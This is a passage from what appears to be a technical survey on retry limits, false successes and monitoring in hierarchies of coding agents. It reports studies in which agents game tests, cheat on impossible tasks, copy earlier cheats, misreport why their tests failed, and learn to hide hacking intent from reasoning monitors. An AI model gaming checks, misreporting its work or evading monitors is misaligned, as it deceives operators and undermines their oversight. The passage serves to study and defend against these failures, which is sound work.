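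| Try | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Accepted, correct | Accepted, wrong | Share of accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 65.0 | 3.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 31.5 | 54% | 12.4 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 3 | 17.2 | 85% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 4 | 13.0 | 96% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |

The agent and the check are the same on every try, but the share of passes that are true falls because the easy tasks pass early and leave the queue. Later tries are mostly on tasks that the agent can rarely do. By the fourth try, a pass is more likely to be false than true.

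Going from one try to four raises the number of correct results from 65 to 81, but it also raises false successes from 3.5 to 8 and cuts escalations from 31.5 to 10.8. If a person at the next level did every escalated task correctly, one try followed by escalation would give 96.5 correct results in all, and four tries would give 92. Four tries would still look better in the orchestrator's own statistics, because the pass rate rises from 68.5% to 89% and the person has a third as much work.

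The same selection affects automated searches for new results. *NOVA* (2026) shows that as a system runs out of valid results to find, even a small false acceptance rate can mean that most of the results it newly accepts are invalid. If the system builds on its earlier results, it may repeat their errors.

### Studies of repeated sampling

The argument about retries comes largely from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled solutions from a range of models on two sets of short programming problems, sometimes drawing 200 or more per problem. They used each problem's standard tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. One problem asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution wrongly converted each number to an integer, but it passed because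 the standard tests contained only integers.

The weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. Many of these models could not match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because their accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first answers. The same comparison applies to a hierarchy such as the queue above, where unlimited retries would get 85% of the results correct and a stronger model that gets 90% right on its first try would do better.

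Stroebl and colleagues then scored retry limits of up to 200. A correct accepted solution earned one point, a false success lost a fixed number of points, returning no solution scored zero, and tries carried no penalty. When a false success lost four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. The false share rose with the number of tries because, as in the table, problems fell into an easy group and a hard group. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Problems with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, which supports improving the check before tuning the retry limit.

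These models are old and the problems small, but later work found the same pattern with a different check. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each maths problem in a set. The check compared only the final answer with the answer key. Three mathematicians with doctorates then read 100 accepted answers from each of three groups, without knowing which group an answer came from.

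| Tries needed before the check had accepted an answer | False acceptances, judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Judged by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. A false acceptance here can have a correct final answer but unsound reasoning, which some users would accept. The first group leaves out problems on which both of the first two answers passed, so 28% overstates the rate for early passes in general.

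Rao and colleagues also prove that the more tries a task takes to pass for the first time, the higher the expected probability that the pass is false. Their argument gives a rule of thumb for a first pass on try *N*. False acceptances alone can explain the pass if the estimated pass rate, about 1/*N*, is no higher than the false acceptance rate *f*. With *f* = 0.1, a first pass on the tenth try is no evidence that the agent can do the task.

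The false acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the solution. Iyengar measured it for 17 models on one of the problem sets that Stroebl and colleagues used, and found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have a larger share of wrong solutions among those that pass. If the weak model is right on 10% of tries and the strong one on 90%, the formula gives 88% correct among the weak model's accepted solutions and 97% among the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to pass the tests, perhaps because it is closer to being right. *f* may therefore change when an orchestrator moves a task to a stronger model.

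False acceptances can even help when many tasks share a fixed number of tries. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a policy that retries each problem until an answer passes the check. At intermediate budgets, the policy solved more problems correctly with a check that sometimes passed wrong answers than with a perfect one, because false acceptances ended work on hard problems sooner and left more tries for the others. An orchestrator can save the same tries without delivering wrong answers by limiting retries and escalating the hard tasks.

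### When the check rejects correct work

The discussion so far assumes that the check passes all correct work (*t* = 1). If *t* is below 1 and false rejections are independent, retrying is a sensible remedy, but false rejections often come from the same faulty check. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied checks that language models write for agents' tasks. Some of these checks rejected every example for their task, good or bad, and they caused between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejections. In one batch of 222 checks, 68 to 75 rejected every example.

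For such a task, *t* is zero and no retry can pass without fooling the check. The first formula then gives zero for the share of accepted results that are correct, so any pass is false. Zhong and colleagues designed their impossible tasks to have this property.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that repeated independent checks of one answer can reduce the check's random errors, whereas rerunning the agent until an answer passes is a search. A fixed test suite usually returns the same result each time, so rerunning it adds little. A model judge's verdicts do vary, but Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. On that benchmark, taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, it lowered that share by a quarter.

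A retry can also ruin work that was already correct. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, worked out when a warning about an answer justifies replacing it with a new attempt. Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry repairs, and *D* the share of flagged correct answers that it damages. The retry increases the number of correct answers only if the share of flagged answers that really are wrong exceeds

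*D* / (*R* + *D*)

Hegde tested this with LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, on 1,319 school maths questions. A detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 correct. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (*R* = 12.3%) and damaged 50 of the correct ones (*D* = 74.6%), a net gain of eight that could easily be due to chance. At those rates, 85.9% of the flags had to be right for retrying to break even, and 87.6% were. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same number of flags would have gained only about 66 questions.

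Repairs were rare because the model was retrying questions it had just failed. In two-thirds of the wrong answers, every equation was true and the mistake was elsewhere, often in the plan, so there was no false equation to correct.

Retries may work much better with current coding agents. In BOBA-Bench, agents repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes after a bare rejection, and about 98% of correct submissions still passed after a needless repair. If a retry fixes 29% of wrong submissions and breaks 2% of correct ones, it is worthwhile when more than about 6.5% of rejections are justified. This calculation leaves out that the repairs of mistakes sometimes broke other working tests. Even so, it suggests that an orchestrator can act on weak warnings, including an agent's own doubts, if its agents rarely damage good work.

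### Retries with feedback

The formulas treat tries as independent, but real tries on one task tend to succeed or fail together. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved an average maths problem on 27% of tries. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

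False acceptances can cluster in the same way. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, agents cheated successfully on 33% of conflicting SWE-bench tasks with one submission. If submissions were independent, ten would raise that share to 98%, but allowing up to ten raised it only to 38%. Some models seldom cheat while others cheat right away, and an agent that can run the tests itself may have tried several solutions before its first submission. The formula for a task the agent can't do therefore overstates the risk when *f* differs widely between tasks and models.

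Feedback has the opposite effect. Test output, like detailed verdicts from a hidden check, helps an agent repair the program and fit the code to the test, so it can raise both *p* and *f*. In the Qwen Team's example from Carbon, a date library, an agent added a condition to the program because of a setting in a visible test.

Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests by five percentage points. In a queue of 100 tasks, ten of which have contradictory tests, these changes would produce 2.7 more passes on sound tasks and 0.5 more false successes. At least 16% of the additional passes would therefore be false, and the share would be higher if some of the new passes on sound tasks were also wrong.

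A record of earlier attempts can lead an agent to cheat even when it contains no trick to copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking their instructions. None cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest attempts fail. The record showed teammates' attempts rather than the agent's own, so the experiment only approximates a retry loop.

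In one experiment, when a cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. The effect depends heavily on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case.

Vaid's results also support clearing the conversation. Among agents given a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they had seen no cheat. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. A retry that keeps the old working directory, as Symphony's does, may undo some of this benefit, because a rejected special case can still be in the code.

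Giving agents a way to stop and ask for help can also reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a short string that asked for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An orchestrator can offer this option on the first attempt and escalate when an agent uses it.

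### When to stop retrying

The best number of tries depends on how much worse a false success is than an escalation. Let *F* be the loss from a false success and *E* the loss from escalating, both relative to a correct result from the current agent. *E* includes the price of the next response, the delay, and the loss from any false successes that response lets through. Let *a* be the chance that the check accepts a correct result on the next try, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

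Escalating now costs *E*. Trying once more, and escalating if the check rejects the result, costs

*bF* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*E*

The second amount is smaller when *bF* < (*a* + *b*)*E*, which gives the rule

*b* / (*a* + *b*) < *E* / *F*

The left side is the share of wrong results among those the check would accept on the next try. The orchestrator should try again only while this share is below the ratio of the two costs. If the try itself has a noticeable cost *c*, the condition becomes *bF* + *c* < (*a* + *b*)*E*, which favours stopping earlier.

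In the queue of easy and hard tasks, 5% of the results accepted on the first try are wrong, then 13%, 34% and 55%. With free tries, the rule gives the following limits:

| Cost of a false success | Highest acceptable share of wrong results | Tries before escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 escalations | 50% | 3 |
| 5 escalations | 20% | 2 |
| 10 escalations | 10% | 1 |
| 25 escalations | 4% | 0 |

In the last row, the agent should not attempt these tasks unless the check improves. If a false success is less than about one and a half times as bad as an escalation, free retries are always worthwhile, because the share of wrong results never rises above 65.5%, the figure for hard tasks alone.

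If nothing changes between tries, an orchestrator needs to look only one try ahead, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Changing the method requires a new calculation, because slower reasoning or a stronger model may raise *p* for the remaining tasks. An orchestrator can therefore have good reason to stop plain retries and still make another attempt with a different method. These calculations are best done from the top of the hierarchy down, since whether escalating to a level is worthwhile depends on what happens there.

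Stroebl and colleagues describe the same trade-off with a model of easy and hard tasks. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B, with tests that passed a quarter of wrong solutions. In the fitted model, 58% of problems were easy, and Llama solved those on 87% of tries and the rest on 13%. From those figures, 16% of the solutions accepted on the first try would be wrong, as would 42% of those accepted on the second and 58% on the third. When the harm of a false success was set at ten times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of tries was zero for almost every language model they examined.

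### What to measure

An operator can measure the share of wrong results among those that pass on each try in a particular system by recording the try on which each result passed, then auditing a sample with hidden tests or a careful human reading. The stopping rule can use these shares directly. Late passes are rare, so a random sample will contain too few of them. The operator should audit every late pass and only a sample of early ones. In the example, the check accepts about two results per 100 tasks on the fourth try, so collecting 100 of them would take about 4,600 tasks. Auditing those 100 would estimate the share of wrong results to within about ten percentage points.

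Planted tasks with contradictory tests measure false acceptance more directly, because every pass is false. If a share *f* of them pass on the first try and more than 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k* pass within *k* tries, later tries are more likely than the first to produce a false pass, and feedback is the likely cause. A total below that figure doesn't rule out an effect of feedback, because differences between tasks lower the total. To test for that effect, the operator has to run the same tasks with and without test output, and in both the old conversation and a fresh one. The operator also has to run ordinary tasks under the same conditions, because a change that prevents false successes may also prevent real repairs.

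*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures cheating as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, not of all solutions, because otherwise a model that failed every visible test would look perfectly honest. Honest errors and gamed checks both count toward *f*, but the audit should record them separately because they need different fixes.

The sample can be fairly small. Iyengar used pilots that typically had 8 to 64 labelled attempts per task to choose how many tries to allow, which models to use and how much to verify. The best version of the method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in each setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The score counts false successes and missing results equally, so an operator with an escalation hierarchy would have to include *F* and *E* in it. The pilot also has to use the agents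 that will do the work, because a new model can change both *p* and *f*. In a related test, forecasts from small samples of older coding agents badly underestimated newer ones.

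## What a supervisor can see when a result only looks right

An audit can estimate what share of accepted results is wrong, but to escalate a particular wrong result, an orchestrator needs a sign that distinguishes it from correct results that passed the same check. Supporters of the four approaches disagree about whether such signs exist. Those who favor restarts expect better monitoring to make most wrong work visible, while those who favor hidden tests and votes think a supervisor needs a second source of answers.

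### From silence to wrong behaviour

The best-understood monitors detect only crashes. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) gave each process a failure detector, a module that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. They describe a detector by its completeness, which means that it eventually suspects every process that crashes, and its accuracy, which limits how often it wrongly suspects a running process.

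In a typical design, every process regularly sends an "is-alive" message. If a message is late, the detector adds the sender to its list of suspected processes. If the message then arrives, the detector removes the sender from the list and waits longer for its messages in future. Some mistakes are unavoidable because a slow process looks like a crashed one. An older system called Isis forced any suspected process to crash, so every process it suspected did crash. Symphony does much the same when it kills an agent after five minutes of silence.

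Detecting wrong behaviour requires knowledge of the work. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov) points out that a fault beyond a crash can't be defined without a description of what the component should have done. In its example, two computers each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the sum to a fourth. If the fourth receives 23, it can detect that at least one of the others is faulty, because no correct sum exceeds 20, but it can't identify which. If it receives 15 when the right sum was 12, it can't detect the fault, because 15 is also a possible sum.

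Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that no detector can find a fault of this last kind. They compare two runs, one with the fault and one without, in which the observers see exactly the same messages. A detector would have to raise an alarm in one run and not in the other, using identical information.

The same argument applies to the date parser, whose test report is identical for a sound repair and for the special case. But the argument holds only for fixed evidence. If the orchestrator also reads the patch, or tests the parser on 29 February 2028, the two cases look different. A supervisor's chance of telling right work from wrong therefore depends on what it records and how often that record differs between the two.

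Haeberlen and Kuznetsov assume that each component has a known algorithm, which determines its correct response to any input. But a coding agent has no such algorithm, and many different patches may be correct. The supervisor therefore has to judge the result, with no expected sequence of steps to check the agent's work against.

### Gray failure

In a gray failure, the users of a component notice a fault that its health monitor misses. Wu traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Peng Huang and others, who considered such failures the cause of most cloud incidents. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018), also led by Huang, describes a case in ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work. Clients could no longer write data, but the leading server kept exchanging heartbeats with the others, so the cluster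 looked healthy. A brief network problem had triggered a bug that blocked a critical part of the program.

Other processes had plenty of evidence of the failure. A database's requests to ZooKeeper timed out, and other servers got errors when they asked the leader for a copy of its state. Programs usually respond to such errors by retrying or using a saved result, without reporting them. Huang, Guo and colleagues built Panorama, which adds reporting code where programs handle these errors. It detected each of 15 real gray failures within seven seconds. The existing detectors they tried caught only one of the 15, after 86 seconds.

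A false success resembles a gray failure, since the agent's process is healthy and the next user of its code is best placed to notice the fault. An orchestrator could collect errors from later tasks and trace them back to earlier ones. However, the next user may be another agent, which might miss the fault.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents notice faults in code they wrote earlier. Ten coding agents built 73 software features in two to ten stages, with each stage extending the last. Hidden tests ran after every stage, but the agents never saw the results. In the stages that followed a failed one, the agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. Three language models labelled the logs, and a human reviewer agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled stages.

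A supervisor could still detect the errors' effects. After a failed stage, agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the later failures. So when a late stage fails, an orchestrator should recheck the earlier stages before retrying it.

### What an agent's own checks reveal

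Agents usually check their work before they stop, so the outcome of that check is an obvious thing to log. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well that outcome indicates whether the work is correct. They ran ten models in the same scaffold on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. Language models read the logs, marked the first point at which the agent had a complete solution, and recorded what its next checks found. The researchers then replayed each run up to that point in a clean environment and applied the official grader to find out whether the solution was right when the agent checked it.

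The counts below are for GPT-5.5. They are reconstructed from the published percentages, so they may be off by one or two.

| First complete solution | Agent's check found an error | Check found no error | No usable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 66 | 66 | 1 | 133 |
| Right | 10 | 118 | 1 | 129 |
| Total | 76 | 184 | 2 | 262 |

The study's main measures follow from these counts.

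| Measure | Counts for GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | All | 100% | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 66 of 133 | 50% | 61% |
| Reported errors that were real | 66 of 76 | 87% | 93% |
| Solutions without a reported error that were right | 118 of 184 | 64% | 52% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | About 50 of 66 | 75% | 49% |

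The agent's check is more reliable when it finds an error than when it passes a solution. On average, 32% of the first complete solutions were right. The share was 52% among those that passed the check and 7% among those in which it found an error.

How far a supervisor can trust a pass depends heavily on how often the agent's first solution is right. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, detected 70% of its wrong solutions, a larger share than GPT-5.5 did. But only 12% of its first solutions were right, so 70% of the solutions it passed were wrong. GPT-5.5 may have detected a smaller share because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

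The 52% applies to the agents' first check, not to the work they finally hand in. They kept working after that check, and 57% of their final results were right. For GPT-5.5, the published figures imply that about 25 of the 66 missed errors were gone by the end of the run. The study also used language models to label the logs, and their labels matched hand-corrected ones between 77% and 87% of the time.

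FeatureArc (Wang et al.) compares the result of the last test an agent ran in each stage with the stage's results on hidden tests for new behaviour. Stages passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the last test passed and 45.2% of the time when it failed. The overall rate was 50.4%, so the last test's result was almost no help in predicting whether a stage would pass the hidden tests.

This seems to conflict with the 93% reliability of reported errors in the terminal study, probably because Luo and colleagues counted errors as soon as the agent found them, whereas a failure at the end of a stage is one the agent decided to leave. In 321 of 367 such stages, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated to its own work or older than it. That was sometimes true, but the agent had checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321. An orchestrator can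 run this check automatically. If the test existed before the task and passed then, the agent's explanation is wrong and the task should escalate.

Many of the missed errors contradicted information the agent already had. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement but checked for the wrong results, so they passed while the hidden tests failed. In 34 of these stages, the specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. In another 12, that expectation followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14, it followed from the existing code.

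An ordinary program can find some of these contradictions. Of 1,304 stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, 236 (18%) failed because the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code. The most common cause of these compilation failures was a mismatch with the required interface, such as a missing function or a wrong type. An orchestrator can compare the names and types in a specification with those in the code before it accepts the work.

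### Eight weeks in one production system

In the benchmark studies, an official grader shows what the agents missed. Production systems have no such grader, and errors there can go unnoticed for weeks. Wu sorted the 22 incidents in the personal-assistant system into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production machine behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | An older shell disabled a watchdog's alarm about its own failure |
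| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| A layer of software dropped the error or its cause | 5 | The operator saw "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" when the real problem was a used-up quota |
| The system turned an error or misplaced text into plausible output | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
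| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The fourth class, which includes the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", is the hardest for a monitor to detect because the output arrives on time and in the expected form. These failures don't always require a language model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, a backup script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it.

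Failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, a backup failed because macOS had denied it access to a disk. The diagnostic tools were also denied access, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. A monitor therefore needs to record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

Checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. Sixty-seven of Wu's checks had their code in a field that the checking program did not read, so for months it ran an empty program for each one and reported a pass. The problem came to light when Wu broke a rule to test a new check and no alarm followed. Operators can test every trigger in an escalation hierarchy this way, by planting a failure it should catch.

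Wu also asked whether the checks already in place could have caught the first 15 incidents. They could not have fully caught any, but would have given a partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards blocked at least part of the same problem in 13 cases. In 12 of the 15, no earlier check had covered the cause.

The study covers one system and has one author, who classified the incidents with the help of an AI model and without an independent reviewer. People found about 70% of the silent failures, but Wu warns that an unusually attentive operator may have raised that share. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have faults that are plain to a reader, but it can't establish how common this is elsewhere.

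### Detectors of gamed checks

Gamed checks may be easier to detect than honest errors because the agent has shaped its work to fit the test. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three ways to detect gamed checks. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard contest problems, with visible tests and a test script that the agents could edit. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. After each attempt, they ran the hidden tests, looked for changes to the test files, and asked language models to judge the final code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases.

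The model judges did well. Among 308 submissions by two of the agents, GPT-5 identified 10 of 12 confirmed hacks and raised 3 false alarms. Both misses came from one problem, whose faulty test the judge had not seen. With only 12 confirmed hacks, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Nobody reviewed most of the unflagged submissions, so there may have been hacks that every method missed.

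The hidden tests were less precise. Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks and three used crude shortcuts that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case. Three more shortcuts passed the hidden tests as well. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests add little to a model judge.

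Changes to the test files were even less useful. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in several runs after its code had passed, probably because it had learned to tidy up in training. It edited the script in one other run, and its solution was correct in all of these runs.

These results need not contradict SpecBench, where hidden tests exposed large gaps in programs that had passed every visible test. EvilGenie measures whether an agent cheated, while SpecBench measures whether the program works. EvilGenie counts the four failures that involved no cheating as false alarms, but an orchestrator should still catch them, and a judge that looks only for cheating would miss them.

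EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample from the same set as the visible ones, and its programs are short, so code that passes one group will usually pass the other. SpecBench's programs are larger, and its hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check only separately.

*hacktrace* (2026) gives each run two labels. The first marks whether the agent took a shortcut. The second also requires that the code passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. An agent that adds a special case but still fails the visible tests is positive on the first label and negative on the second, so the same detector can look accurate or inaccurate depending on the label. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that more capable monitors are better at separating hacking from honest failure.

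Even a good judge raises mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's review of 789 GPT-5 runs, which found 18 hacks. METR's judge missed 16.7% of hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would flag 15 hacks and about 35 honest runs. The judge may still be worth using, because a person would have to read about 50 runs instead of 789.

### Reading the model's reasoning

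Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it to learn the purpose of a change. In the date parser, the patch contains an odd special case, and the model might have written in its reasoning that the case is meant to get the tenth test to pass.

The main early evidence comes from a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. According to Ghosh, their monitor caught 95% of two recurring kinds of hack when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. But this advantage disappeared after heavy training against the monitor, because the model learned to hide its intentions and continued hacking.

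Reasoning can also become less informative when the reward is flawed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained on such rewards. The models hacked at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task. The paper reports that the monitor's main weakness was missed hacks. On coding tasks, the monitor worked when the reasoning contained a draft of the solution and failed when the reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases.

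A stronger monitor caught more of the coding hacks because it could check whether the drafts were correct. It did not help on a task where models exploited a judge's bias, since their reasoning rarely mentioned the bias. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the work is honest, although reasoning that describes a hack is strong evidence that it isn't.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones that made random errors, to find out what keeps a monitor effective when developers train a model against it. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. This is probably because a model can learn which hacks a real monitor tends to miss, while random errors have no pattern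 to learn.

An orchestrator that uses a monitor only to trigger escalation puts no training pressure on the model. But if it tells the agent what the monitor flagged and retries until nothing is flagged, it selects for faults that the monitor misses, so escalating a flagged run is probably safer than retrying it.

A supervisor cannot always see a model's reasoning. The interface Ghosh used to run the Claude models leaves it out by default, so a company using another company's model may be able to monitor only the actions and outputs.

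### Signals an orchestrator can log

A supervisor can get simpler signals from the files and the log of tool calls. The table compares several of these signals with a model judge. Ghosh's figures come from cheats on impossible tasks and honest passes on the original tasks, while those of Gabor and colleagues come from the contest problems.

| Signal | Gamed checks caught | False alarms | Source |
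|---|---|---|---|
| Test files differ at the end of the run | 0 of 55 | 0 of 202 | Ghosh |
| Values from the tests appear in the solution | 20 of 44 | 0 of 202 | Ghosh |
| All fixed rules together | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 | Ghosh |
| Keyword search of the full record | 13 of 55 | 10 of 202 | Ghosh |
| GPT-5 reads the problem and final code | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 | Gabor and colleagues |

The search for test values raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the cheats. Fixed rules can also raise false alarms for trivial reasons. An early version of Ghosh's rules flagged a Python variable called `nc` because a networking program has the same name.

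The rules performed much better on artificial cheats. Ghosh scripted 140 of them, some with the test values disguised, and the rules missed only two kinds. The rules missed about half of the cheats the models devised themselves. An operator who tests a detector only on planted cheats may therefore overestimate it, because those cheats reflect what the designer already had in mind.

How well test-file changes reveal cheating depends on the model and the task. They revealed none of the cheats Ghosh reported, but would have revealed most of the Claude models' cheats on one part of ImpossibleBench. Logging these changes takes almost no effort, so an orchestrator can use them to decide when to restore the original tests and rerun them. That check would have cleared the Gemini CLI runs without involving a person.

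Missing evidence is another possible signal. The agent may report that its tests passed when the log contains no test run, or blame a failure on old code without testing it. A program can check for both. None of these studies measured how often such gaps appear in wrong work or in good work, so an operator would have to measure this on its own tasks. The number of failed tests before a pass is less promising, since it did not distinguish cheating runs from honest ones in Ghosh's data.

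All these signals are better at detecting gamed checks than honest errors. An agent that mistakenly treats every fourth year as a leap year doesn't edit the test files or copy test values, and its reasoning shows no intent to cheat.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would apply all of these signals to the same ordinary work. Researchers could collect accepted results from real projects, with full logs, and use independent hidden tests and careful review by people who know the code to find which results were wrong. They would have to check results that no detector had flagged as well. They could then report each signal's hits and false alarms, separately for honest errors and gamed checks. If 5% of accepted results were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would include about 50 false successes, enough to estimate a signal's hit rate to within about 14 percentage points.

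A smaller experiment could test directly whether false successes leave a trace. Researchers would pair each one with a correct solution to the same task that passed the same check, then test whether a detector given both records could identify the wrong one. If the best detectors did no better than chance, this would suggest that the failures were effectively unobservable from those records, in Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's sense, and the orchestrator would need new evidence such as a hidden test. If they did much better, the researchers should repeat the experiment on work from agents that had retried until the detector no longer flagged the result.

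## Whether a stronger model, a reviewing model or a person judges better

When a trigger fires, the orchestrator must decide where to send the task next. A stronger model usually does the work again, a reviewing model comments on what the agent did, and a person may do either. Designers tend to order these levels by price and assume that the more expensive ones judge better. The third disagreement is over whether that assumption holds, since a level with the same blind spots as the one below it will approve the same mistakes.

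*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a formula for the damage. Suppose that a share *p* of results is correct, that every level passes all correct work, and that a share *u* of the wrong results would get past every level. Then, however many levels there are, the share of correct results among those that pass them all cannot exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*)

If 80% of results are correct and 10% of the wrong ones get past every level, at most 97.6% of accepted results can be correct. If 30% of the wrong ones get past, the limit is 93%. Near the limit, another level helps only if it catches errors that all the others miss.

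### Cascades and routers

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, a program estimates how good the answer is, and a more expensive model takes over if the estimate is low. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to FrugalGPT, a system by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that learned when to move a question from one commercial model to the next. A router instead picks a model before any has answered.

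The estimate of answer quality often matters more than the choice of models. Suppose a cheap model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a strong one solves those 60 and 20 more. An orchestrator that escalates 40 tasks at random solves about 68. If it escalates exactly the 40 that the cheap model got wrong, it solves 80. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) reports this pattern in its experiments. With accurate estimates of quality, its router beat an ordinary cascade by 11%. On tasks with no accurate estimator, its best method beat the alternatives by at most 1.2%.

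For code, a test run is a ready-made estimate, and Hudes used one. SWE-Router makes its estimate earlier, after a cheap model has worked on a bug for three turns. A small trained model reads the log and predicts whether the cheap model will succeed. If the predicted chance of success is too low, a strong model starts again from the original task. It does not see the log, because a strong model that reads a weak one's reasoning tends to repeat its mistakes.

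Son and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0 means no better than dividing the tasks between the models at random for the same money, and 1 means the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's price. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, SWE-Router scored 0.78. A version that read only the task description scored about 0.63. But the estimator was trained on runs labeled as passed or failed by the projects' tests. A run that gamed those tests counted as a success, so nothing in this training would teach the router to escalate a similar run.

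Mukunda NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, looked at which tasks different models solve. On three sets of coding tasks, the strongest model also solved between 77% and 94% of what weaker models solved, and no learned router beat simply using the strongest model every time. Passing a hard task sideways to a different model of similar strength will therefore seldom rescue it. (SWE-Router did slightly better than its strong model alone at some settings, so the overlap isn't complete.)

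Their own system first has a small model explore the project and write about a page of notes, including the files involved, dead ends and a test meant to reproduce the bug. A program runs the test and deletes the claim that it reproduces the bug if it doesn't fail as described. This check removed most of the claims. A router then picks one of four models to do the repair. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks, compared with 158 for the best single model, at $0.23 per solved task instead of $1.27. Always giving the notes to the cheapest of the four models worked just as well, so the savings came from the checked notes rather than the router.

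Switching models in the middle of a task is riskier. In *TwinRouterBench* (2026), three routers chose a model for each step. They cut costs by 35% to 92% on four kinds of work but lost money on a fifth, SWE-bench, where using too weak a model for one step can ruin the whole run.

### Stronger workers against the same check

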